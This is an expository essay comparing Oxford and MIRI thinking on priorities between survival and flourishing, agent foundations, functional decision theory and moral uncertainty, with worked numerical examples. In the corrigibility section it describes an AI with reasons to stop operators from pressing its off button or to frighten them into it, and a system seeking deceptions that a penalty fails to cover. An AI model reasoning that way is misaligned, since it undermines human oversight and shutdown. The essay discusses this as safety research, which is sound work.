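If failing to survive is worth about 0, the expected value of the future is about S × F. (This leaves out the chance of dying out in later centuries, which MacAskill treats as fixed. It also assumes that F is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than extinction, raising S would do harm.)

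Ending the risk of catastrophe would raise S to 1 and the expected value from SF to F, a gain of (1 − S)F. Perfecting the surviving future would raise F to 1 and the expected value from SF to S, a gain of S(1 − F). The second gain minus the first is S − F, so there is more to gain from flourishing exactly when S is greater than F.

| Case | S | F | Gain from ending catastrophe risk | Gain from perfecting the surviving future |
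|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's illustration | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Catastrophe very likely | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Survivors do well by default | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

In MacAskill's illustration, 36 times as much is at stake in flourishing as in survival. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe. In the second case, about twice as much is at stake in survival as in flourishing. Both rows make the same assumptions about ethics and the quality of the future, so the priority changes because the probability of catastrophe does. At 20%, flourishing comes first, as Forethought holds, while at 95% survival does, as MIRI holds.

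Here, a difference in one number is enough to produce the difference in priorities. If Oxford and MIRI were independent traditions, we would expect their premises to clash.

MacAskill made much the same point to a critic on LessWrong, who had objected that nobody who looks at AI closely can put the risk of disaster below 10%, so humanity can't be close to the maximum chance of survival. MacAskill answered that his example assumes a 20% risk, and that if flourishing is at 10% or less, his argument requires only that the risk be below 90%. He added that the argument gets much weaker as p(doom) rises. The critic largely agreed.

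A p(doom) needs converting before it goes into the formula, though. The wide definition of existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of the future's value, which includes a future where humanity survives but settles permanently for a tenth of what it could have had. MacAskill counts that future as survival, because he reserves "catastrophe" for futures whose value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. So someone using the wide definition could accept every number in the first row and still report a p(doom) far above 20%.

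A further complication, and a good example of a crucial consideration, is that preventing a catastrophe is evidence that the world was in bad shape. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and flourishing is 10%, as in the first row. But 95% of the catastrophes that people could prevent are in badly run worlds. Given a successful rescue, expected flourishing falls to 1.9%, so saving the world is worth only about a fifth of what it seemed. They mention an opposing consideration, that AI may be most dangerous in worlds where computers can also produce the most value, but find it weaker.

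This correction makes little difference to a pessimist. If the risks in the example are instead 92% in the well-run world and 98% in the badly run one, for an average of 95%, nearly every world needs saving. The fact that a world needed rescuing is then very weak evidence of which kind it is, and expected flourishing falls only from 10% to 9.7%. The correction therefore widens the disagreement between the two camps, because it gives only the optimist another reason to work on flourishing.

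### How good a surviving future would be

The third row of the table shows that the ranking doesn't depend on p(doom) alone. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, survival is still the top priority if the future would be 90% as good as possible anyway, provided we survive.

The LessWrong critic thought that solving alignment would probably lead to near-optimal flourishing, because most people would want a good future for others if they had long enough to think about it. The critic also thought that failing to solve alignment would kill everyone. Another reader replied that people have very different ideas of near-optimal flourishing, and that alignment researchers are putting off the question of whose idea a powerful AI should follow.

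If F is low enough, even someone pessimistic about survival should put improving the future ahead of reducing the risk. In a 2022 book, MacAskill put the value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of what it could be. With F at 1% and a 5% chance of survival, ending the risk would add about 0.0095 in expected value, while perfecting the future would add 0.0495. MIRI's case for putting survival first therefore depends on both a high p(doom) and a future that is reasonably good by default.

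MacAskill now puts F at 5% to 10%. He and Moorhouse argue for this partly by asking readers to picture a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people in a peaceful world with a restored natural environment. They then list ways this world could still have lost most of what was possible without bothering the people who live there. Its people might own digital minds as software and treat them much worse than they should. They might instead give digital minds the vote and be outnumbered at once, which would be a disaster if human values have a special importance. Or they might stay in one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies.

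A toy model shows how such mistakes could add up. It treats the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03 and a very good one, at the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48. So the average is around 6.5% of what is feasible, close to MacAskill's own estimate. But this result depends mostly on the number of factors. With two factors the average is about 26% of the very good future, and with ten it's about 2%. Nobody knows how many things have to go right, or whether they are independent, so I think the model helps explain how F could be low but is only weak evidence that it is.

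The more serious argument is about how value grows with resources. If twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good, a perfect Milky Way has only one 20-billionth of the value humanity could achieve, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The obvious objection is that value levels off, so that one happy solar system already provides most of what anyone should want.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that very few versions of this reply succeed. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains many alien civilisations, humanity's share is too small to get anywhere near it. If it applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how goods and bads combine. If goods and bads each have their own ceiling, a single star system's worth of misery, among 10²² stars, could cancel most of the good. The remaining option, subtracting bads from goods before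 applying the ceiling, does make a near-best future easy to reach. But it has the odd implication that, in a universe where enormous amounts of happiness and misery exactly balance, adding one pleasant solar system would take the total from no better than extinction to nearly perfect.

I find this argument by elimination fairly strong against people who want a tidy formula for value, but weaker against everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set aside views on which some futures can't be compared.

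An F of 10% also has a consequence many people will find hard to accept. By definition, a future worth 0.1 is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who would much prefer the guaranteed future to the gamble thinks F is higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that it can be wrong to take a gamble even if its expected value is higher.

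People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what is good and pursue it, because present agreement is mostly about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. They put more hope in a minority with the right values trading with everyone else. Considering these possibilities, without any new data, moved MacAskill's estimate from under 1% to about 10%, before further analysis brought it down a little. For someone who puts S at 80%, none of this uncertainty changes the order, since survival would come first only if F exceeded 80%.

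### Whether anyone can improve it

Money spent on an enormous problem is wasted if nobody can do anything about it. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view and says it is why he isn't confident that flourishing should come before survival.

Efforts to improve the future beyond preventing extinction face considerable practical difficulties. Most people badly want to avoid extinction, and warnings can move them to act, but hardly anyone cares whether people thousands of years from now make a subtle moral mistake. Some improvements, such as rights for AIs, may be against the interests of people alive today. A company can pay for alignment research without anyone's permission, whereas rules for digital minds or distant galaxies need governments to agree. Work on problems that arise late in the development of superintelligence may be pointless now if AIs will soon do it better.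 New fields also take years to build, so much of the effort may come too late.

MacAskill and Trammell reply mainly by pointing to the growth of work on AI takeover. Not long ago, they write, a donor worried about takeover had almost nowhere to give except FHI and MIRI, and they themselves were very sceptical that anyone could make progress. Dozens of organisations now work on the problem. They expect work on flourishing to grow in the same way, and suggest starting with small present-day versions of the large questions, such as what values to give current AI models and who may mine asteroids. The precedent shows that a field can grow after looking hopeless, but it is one field, chosen because it grew, and its growth is weak evidence that it has made catastrophe less likely.

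They also compare the two problems using rough numbers. They think non-flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as non-survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on. The neglect and the difficulty roughly cancel out, which would leave flourishing ahead by a factor of about 100. Yet they conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark". Their caution is sensible, but it suggests that they don't much trust their estimate of difficulty, which the final ranking depends on.

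Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether it is safer to pursue survival or flourishing. One argued that promoting flourishing is more robust, because survival is good only if the future is good. Another replied that this isn't true in practice, since giving digital minds rights might protect them from abuse but also disempower humans almost immediately. That reader considered preventing human extinction one of the most robust things anyone can do. MacAskill accepted that particular efforts to promote flourishing might not be robust. This is another case of complex cluelessness, and the problem seems worse for flourishing than for survival, because survival is easier to verify.

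Moorhouse later took questions on the same forum, in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. One reader asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that, according to the series, humanity will probably miss. The reader compared society to a ship, and thought it better to improve the ship so that it reliably drifts towards better waters. MacAskill's position is closer to this than the question implies. He warns against committing to any particular ideal future, and recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can find its own way to a very good outcome.

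Another reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* thought that low flourishing was a reason to pause AI development immediately, to give people time to work out how AIs could become competent moral advisers. Someone tentatively replied that an international pause would be perhaps ten times as useful in two years, when AI could help more with the thinking. So someone can accept MacAskill's numbers rather than MIRI's and still want AI development to stop.

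Moorhouse also said that longtermism is "rarely a crux" when he chooses between projects at Forethought, because most of its topics could matter enormously within people's own lifetimes. He was speaking only for himself, and about choices within an organisation that had already chosen to focus on advanced AI. The argument for prioritising AI over malaria nets still depends in large part on the size of the future.

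## Agent foundations and the dispute over decision theory

Someone who accepts MacAskill's calculations about survival and flourishing can arrive at MIRI's priorities by assigning a higher probability to catastrophe. Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, divides MacAskill and MIRI's researchers more deeply, because they can agree on every number in a problem and still disagree about which choice is rational. The dispute grew out of MIRI's attempt to work out what an ideal agent would be before anyone builds a superintelligent one.

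### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the case for MIRI in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, using the example of two engineers who had an evolutionary algorithm design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would have left out those computers, so it would never have revealed this behavior. A superintelligent system could find much stranger shortcuts, with much worse results. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing isn't enough, and that developers also need to understand why a system will keep behaving well outside the tests.

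That requires developers to know exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and why their design solves it. Nobody can explain why a design works until it exists, but people could start describing the problem in 2014, and MIRI took on that work.

Soares and Fallenstein compare the task to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out every possible continuation as a tree and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but without knowing the ideal solution, it's hard to say why a practical shortcut in a chess program should work. MIRI wanted to describe an ideal solution for general intelligence, as Shannon had for chess.

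Soares and Fallenstein were happy to wait and let early AI systems solve many problems, but not alignment, because nobody can safely ask a system that has reasons to deceive its makers how to stop it deceiving them. They also worried that engineers might reach superintelligence without understanding why their methods worked. They conceded that a better theory of reasoning might also help people build more capable AI, but expected it to help more with alignment.

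### What MIRI worked on

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, starting with one on corrigibility, which includes the problem of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Suppose an AI expects 10 units of whatever it values if it keeps working, and 0 if its operators press the off button. It then has a reason to keep them away from the button. If they offer it 15 units for being switched off, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to frighten them into pressing it.

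Stuart Armstrong of FHI proposed making the reward for shutting down equal to what the AI would have got by continuing, in this case 10, so that it would gain nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. Soares and Fallenstein call this a partial solution. One remaining problem is that an AI that is indifferent to the button has no reason to repair it or to put one in the more powerful systems it designs. Penalizing the AI for deceiving people doesn't look promising either, because a clever system would look for deceptions that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

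Researchers at Oxford had partly answered the first problem on MIRI's list before the joint paper of 2015. MIRI's agenda draws on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* throughout, and it cites MacAskill's Oxford thesis on how to act when unsure what is right.

The agenda also covers logical uncertainty. Someone with the full blueprint of a complicated machine may still not know which of two chutes it will drop a ball from, because working it out takes too long. An AI predicting the results of a complicated plan would be in the same position. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance, since it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. In 2014, all the proposals for assigning probabilities in such cases had serious faults. One had very attractive properties, but two researchers had proved that no computer could even approximate it.

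MIRI made its clearest progress here. In 2016 its researchers published logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as proofs come in. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market, which count as reasonable if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but that matters little if its purpose is to show how the problem could be solved in principle, as Shannon's tree search did for chess. However, logical induction doesn't settle how to reason about what would happen if a mathematical truth were false, which functional decision theory requires.

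Embedded agency is the broadest of the problems. In an idealised model like AIXI, the agent stands outside the world and exchanges signals with it, whereas a real AI would be a program running on a computer inside the world it is reasoning about. If people tell it to make diamonds, and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, it has to work out what counts as a diamond when it discovers that its best theory of physics isn't written in terms of atoms. If it designs a smarter successor, it can't check every move the successor will make, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It could try to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, but results related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a formal system reasoning this way about itself becomes inconsistent. MIRI found partial ways round this in toy models. Two of its researchers,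 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, later brought these questions together under the name "embedded agency", mainly organising them rather than answering them.

### Whether advanced AI will be an agent

All this research is most useful if advanced AI resembles an agent. Drexler's FHI report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), is the best-known Oxford argument that it doesn't have to. He started from the way people develop AI, with teams using tools to build systems for particular tasks. If developers gradually automate this process, AI can improve very quickly without any one system rewriting itself. The result would be a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services. Each could be superhuman at its own job and still have a limited task and budget. Drexler accepted that someone could also build a single agent with long-range goals.

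The usual reply is that people will want agents anyway. A manager would rather hand a whole project to one agent than coordinate fifty services, and an AI that doesn't wait for approval at every step will often finish sooner. A service that can run a long project also has to plan and get around obstacles, so it starts to look like the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

The reply has proved the better forecast of what people would buy. By 2026 companies openly sell AI agents that choose their own steps once a customer gives them a goal and some tools. Part of Drexler's picture still holds, since one model can handle many separate jobs, most of which end when the user has what they asked for. MIRI's worst fears concern lasting goals, and a product that pursues a customer's goal for an afternoon may have no lasting goal of its own. Drexler seems to have overestimated how content people would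 be with narrow services, but the sale of agents doesn't prove MIRI right about the goals such systems have.

People in Berkeley had doubts about MIRI's picture similar to Drexler's. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student there, doubted that future systems would divide neatly into an objective and a model of the world. The systems he saw, trained by trial and reward, looked to him like a "grab bag of heuristics". But he didn't rule out agents. If human-level AI arrived within 20 years by essentially current techniques, he thought there was a 70% chance it would contain something like a learned optimiser, a part that searches for ways to reach a goal. Adam Gleave, another Berkeley student, gave about a 10% chance to a caricature of MIRI's position, that any design without a mathematical foundation is unsafe. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI's research but had strong reservations about it.

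### The end of the programme

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In July 2016 it renamed the agenda to distinguish it from a second one it would pursue in parallel. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on more engineering-heavy projects, although in January 2021 MIRI still described itself on its homepage as doing "foundational mathematical research" and listed the papers on logical induction and embedded agency.

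In August 2024, Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of its turn to policy and public communication, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. MIRI kept some alignment research, but much less than before. At least some of the researchers seem to have meant to continue elsewhere, since a reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wished "the new Agent Foundations team" well.

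MIRI dropped the research because its priorities had changed, not because it had found the theory mistaken. But MIRI had said that certain insights had to come before superintelligence, and when the team closed, it had no satisfactory theory of corrigibility or embedded agents. The argument about decision theory has continued since then.

### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out MIRI's theory by comparing it with two older ones. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in B if the prediction was that she would take only B, and otherwise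 left B empty.

All three theories tell her to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. They disagree about which probability to use:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given that she does the act, so everything that correlates with the act counts.
- Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of the outcome if she were to change the act, along with whatever the act causes, and leave everything else as it is.
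- Functional decision theory (FDT) uses the probability of the outcome if her decision procedure were to produce that act. Anything that depends on the procedure changes too, including an accurate prediction of it.

On EDT, she takes only B, because that is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

On CDT, she can't affect what the predictor has already done. If the probability that B is full is *p*, taking only B is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. But a good predictor anticipates this reasoning, so people who follow it usually find B empty.

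FDT gives the same figures as EDT, $990,000 and $11,000, but for a different reason. The predictor has worked out what the woman's way of deciding would lead her to do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the woman to two calculators on opposite sides of the world working out the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. With these prizes, taking only B has the higher expected value under both EDT and FDT if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

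EDT and FDT lead to different choices in the smoking lesion problem, a thought experiment in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone following EDT avoids smoking because it would be evidence that they have the lesion. Someone following FDT smokes because the lesion causes the cancer and doesn't depend on a prediction of their decision.

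| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take only B | Take only B |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent and full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take only B |
| Paying a driver after a rescue from the desert | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Blackmail by an accurate predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

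The last three rows are the odd ones. In the desert case, a driver will rescue a dying traveller only if she expects to receive $1,000 when they reach the city, and she is very good at spotting lies. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying. But travellers who know they will reason this way can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them to die.

In the blackmail case, FDT's recommendation depends on how likely the blackmailer is to make a mistake. The victim can pay $1,000 or suffer $1,000,000 of damage, and the blackmailer goes ahead only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so someone following FDT refuses, even after receiving the letter. If the chance is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the same person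 pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face such problems often, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people. They also say the right decision theory should endorse its own use. Someone following CDT would, if she could, change herself to stop using it in future problems of this kind, which they consider a serious flaw in the theory.

Applying FDT requires working out what else would change if a decision procedure had a different output. That output is a mathematical fact, so supposing it were different is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what would change, and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

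### The Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill examined FDT at the suggestion of Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with both MIRI and FHI. MacAskill apologised for the note's sloppiness and said he was "not much of a decision theorist". His main example has dominated the debate since.

A man must take one of two open boxes. He can see a live bomb in the Left box, and if he takes that box, he will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated him to see which box he would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted he would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted he would take Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The man is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from his choice or predict him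 again.

Someone following CDT or EDT takes Right, pays $100 and lives, while someone following FDT takes Left. He reasons that if his way of deciding led to Left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen Left too, so there would have been no bomb. As a policy, choosing Left carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while choosing Right costs $100 practically every time. Left has the better average outcome unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

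MacAskill thinks this is absurd, because the man can see the bomb. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one. He considers FDT's advice here much less plausible than even the worst advice from its rivals.

(The case needs some tidying. A commenter on MacAskill's note asked whether the simulated man sees a bomb too. If he doesn't, the real man can take Right on seeing one without changing the prediction, and the problem disappears. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) fixes this by having the predictor predict what he would do on seeing a bomb in Left.)

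Demski replied that the choice is best judged by the probabilities that held before the prediction. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how people come to face it, and should judge a policy by how it does across all the ways the story could have gone. MacAskill's story gives an error rate, so it also covers the 10²⁴ − 1 cases in which a man who would take Left finds no bomb and keeps his $100. Judging policies this way is the central idea of updateless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Wei Dai, which Demski thinks expresses the aim of FDT more clearly.

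MacAskill thought that this standard gave silly results elsewhere. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds that hummus is better. Judged by their earlier beliefs, they should still choose avocado. Demski answered that, even by those beliefs, the best policy is to taste both and then choose the nicer one. He is right about the sandwiches, because no one filled them according to a prediction of what the eater would do after tasting them, so new information changes the best choice in the ordinary way. The two standards recommend different choices only when something in the situation depends on how a person would respond to the evidence, as in the bomb case.

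Defenders of FDT often say that MacAskill considers only the one unlucky case. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) quotes a comparison of this to pointing at passengers whose plane crashed. That is a fair reply to anyone who says the policy is bad on average. But the passengers made their choice before the crash, whereas the man with the bomb can still avoid it. A closer comparison would be a passenger who stays in a burning plane next to an open door because staying aboard was the best policy at take-off.

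MacAskill's less famous objections may be stronger. In one, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Because she isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, FDT seems to treat the link between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the case looks much like Newcomb's problem. Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. Whether it is doing the same sums depends on whether the minus sign means "positive" in that country, and nothing inside the calculator determines that.

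Soares and Fallenstein had asked nearly the same question in 2014. They wanted to know whether a program still counts as a copy of an agent if it is written in a different language, or behaves the same way only 98% of the time. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be correct if we assume that the predictor and the chooser depend on the same procedure. Even if this is right, it doesn't answer MacAskill's complaint that nobody has said when the assumption holds.

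### What counts as doing better

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at Edinburgh, had already refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear in places, neglected earlier work such as David Gauthier's, and criticized rival theories carelessly. Journals were not closed to the topic, since the *Journal of Philosophy* published a related paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein in 2020.

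Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong. He considers it insane to accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer $1, given that the blackmail has already happened and will never happen again. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares thought they had a neutral argument for FDT, because people who follow it end up richer. Schwarz replied that this depends on which people are compared. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do better, since they pay $1 and avoid ruin. Among people who might attract a blackmailer, those who follow FDT do better, since blackmailers mostly leave them alone. A reader objected that people who follow FDT hardly ever face the situations in which it does worse. Schwarz answered that he would test a theory across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. This is the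 same disagreement as the one over the bomb, and more examples won't settle it.

Schwarz gives one example in which FDT looks bad even when scored generously. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing they would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a man following CDT has none and is better off. One reply, in a discussion of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that a winning agent has the children.

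Experiments can't settle the dispute either. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, found that FDT did well on classic game theory problems and had it compete with the other theories in simulated evolution. Such a simulation can show which habits spread in a given environment. But Schwarz already accepts that selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT in a world like ours, and he still thinks its advice is wrong.

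The two sides disagree much less about what kind of agent to build. MacAskill praises the rationalists for asking what sort of agent to be, a subject he thinks academic decision theorists neglect. He suggests using CDT to evaluate characters and rules as well as acts. On this view, it can be right to become someone who cooperates or keeps promises, even if some of the resulting acts are irrational. Schwarz would change what the agent cares about. For example, two prisoners who are copies of each other might get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish prisoner following CDT confesses. If she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, she counts the total years, which are two if both stay silent and ten otherwise. CDT then recommends silence, because it is never worse than confessing and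 sometimes better.

So none of them would build a purely selfish agent that follows CDT at every step. MacAskill adds that the best procedure for an AI would depend on its environment and computing power, and would be messier than any of the three theories. An ideal theory could still guide the design of that procedure, as Shannon's tree guided chess programs, but only if it is the right one, and they disagree about which theory that is.

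*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* calls the debate an impasse and proposes a way around it. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who expects to meet a blackmailer should bind herself in advance not to pay, if she can. The paper suggests making one general promise now, to do whatever it would have been best to have promised. Someone who keeps that promise will act just as FDT recommends, including taking the Left box, but can admit that the act is irrational at the time and do it out of loyalty to their past self. This makes it easier to see why anyone would take Left. It doesn't persuade people like MacAskill that taking Left is rational, and its author personally thinks the LessWrong view is closer to the truth.

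The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, presents the dispute as one between analytic philosophers and rationalists, who disproportionately live in the Bay Area. A reader on LessWrong replied that many accomplished philosophers now work in industry, including at AI companies, and that a good number of them accept some form of FDT. Neither gives numbers to support their claim about philosophers. But Schwarz belongs to neither the Oxford nor the Bay Area circle, and MacAskill describes the two sides as the rationality community and academic decision theorists. In this dispute, Oxford mostly represents academic philosophy in general.

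### Hedging between theories

MacAskill's own work on decision theory favors weighing the rival theories over choosing one. The EA Forum's *Decision-theoretic uncertainty* lists two of his papers on what to do when unsure which theory is right, both in the *Journal of Philosophy*. In "Smokers, Psychos, and Decision-Theoretic Uncertainty" (2016), he treats the theories much as he treats rival moral theories. A person gives each decision theory a probability, considers how much is at stake according to each, and chooses the act that does best overall.

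In the version of Newcomb's problem above, CDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000, while EDT favours taking only B by $979,000. Someone who hedges this way takes only B if they give EDT more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. If B could hold at most $2,000, EDT's advantage would shrink to $960, and they would need to give EDT at least a 51% chance of being right. This fits how many people react to such puzzles, as they are more willing to give up the extra $1,000 when the other prize is huge.

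"The Evidentialist's Wager" (2021), which MacAskill wrote with Shulman and three others, extends the idea to people who care about others. Suppose a thousand people who think alike each face Newcomb's problem, and each cares about the others' winnings as much as their own. On EDT, one person's choice is evidence about what all the others will do, so about a thousand times as much is at stake. On CDT, the stakes are still $1,000. A one in a million chance that EDT is right is about enough to justify taking only B. In a large universe with many similar minds, an altruist could follow EDT almost everywhere while thinking it is probably false.

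The same method gives a firm answer about the bomb. If burning to death is treated, for simplicity, as a $10 million loss, FDT favours Left by about $100 and the other theories favour Right by nearly $10 million. Someone who hedges should therefore take Right unless they are more than 99.999% sure of FDT. This figure depends on measuring the stakes under different theories on one scale, which is hard to justify.

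A defender of FDT would also object that the calculation starts after the man has seen the bomb, which assumes that MacAskill's side of the dispute is right. The hedger's policy loses $100 in practically every case if it is measured from before the prediction. The hedger also needs a rule for combining the theories, and faces the same kind of uncertainty about which rule to use. MIRI was trying to design a system that might rewrite its own rules with nobody watching, and it wanted a theory that such a system would have no reason to abandon. A person who hedges can change their mind after a bad result, but MIRI's researchers didn't expect to get a second try with a superintelligence.

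## Moral uncertainty and whose values AI should serve

MacAskill's method of hedging between decision theories began as a way of hedging between moral theories. People have to act even when they don't know which moral theory is right, and so does an AI system that has been told to do good. Oxford philosophers have mostly studied how people should handle this uncertainty, while Yudkowsky started with AI and asked what its builders could tell it to do without putting themselves in charge of everyone else's future.

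### Weighing moral theories

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that one moral theory is right and a 40% chance that another is. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call these probabilities her credences. They also score each option's choiceworthiness under each theory, meaning how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is right. She should maximise expected choiceworthiness by multiplying each score by her credence in the theory, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total.

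| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −50 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 54 + 32 = 86 |

If she follows only the theory she finds more likely, she picks A. Weighting both theories by their probability leads her to pick B, which is only slightly worse than A if theory 1 is right and far better if theory 2 is.

Following the most likely moral theory also makes a person's choice depend on how she divides up the theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival follows utilitarianism. If she then distinguishes two versions of it and gives each 30%, the rival becomes the most likely theory and she follows that instead, even though both versions of utilitarianism recommend the same act.

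She could instead choose whichever act is most likely to be right, but that ignores how much is at stake. In one of the book's cases, Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. The third looks like the sensible choice, although she is certain that it's wrong.

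The argument for weighting is that people already deal with other kinds of uncertainty this way. The 1,000th digit of pi is a fixed mathematical fact, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. Moral and factual uncertainty can also be hard to tell apart. A diner may wonder whether a chicken counts as a person without knowing if her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if what she ought to order depended on which kind of doubt she had.

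The main difficulty is comparing values across theories. The table uses the same unit for both theories, but a theory's own rankings don't fix the size of its unit. If a point under theory 2 is worth less than about 0.115 of a point under theory 1, A is the better option.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy. For example, two versions of utilitarianism that disagree only about whether animals count give a human life the same value, which can serve as a common unit. Where theories have no common unit, they would rescale each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of spread, to give each theory an equal say. But applying this to the two options in the table makes the gap between A and B the same size under both theories, so the answer goes back to A, the option the more likely theory favors. The example therefore supports B only if the two theories are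 comparable without this rescaling.

Theories with very high stakes cause a further problem. In one example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. An infinite loss multiplied by 1% is still infinite, so he must let the ten people die. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting them die is infinitely wrong, and then the calculation has no answer. MacAskill and colleagues point out that ordinary decision theory has the same problem with a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to cover both cases, but admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory one.

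### A parliament of theories

On Overcoming Bias, Bostrom (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament, an idea he was working on with Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote, which doesn't require a common scale. Bostrom offered the parliament as "a kind of metaphor" that seemed roughly right.

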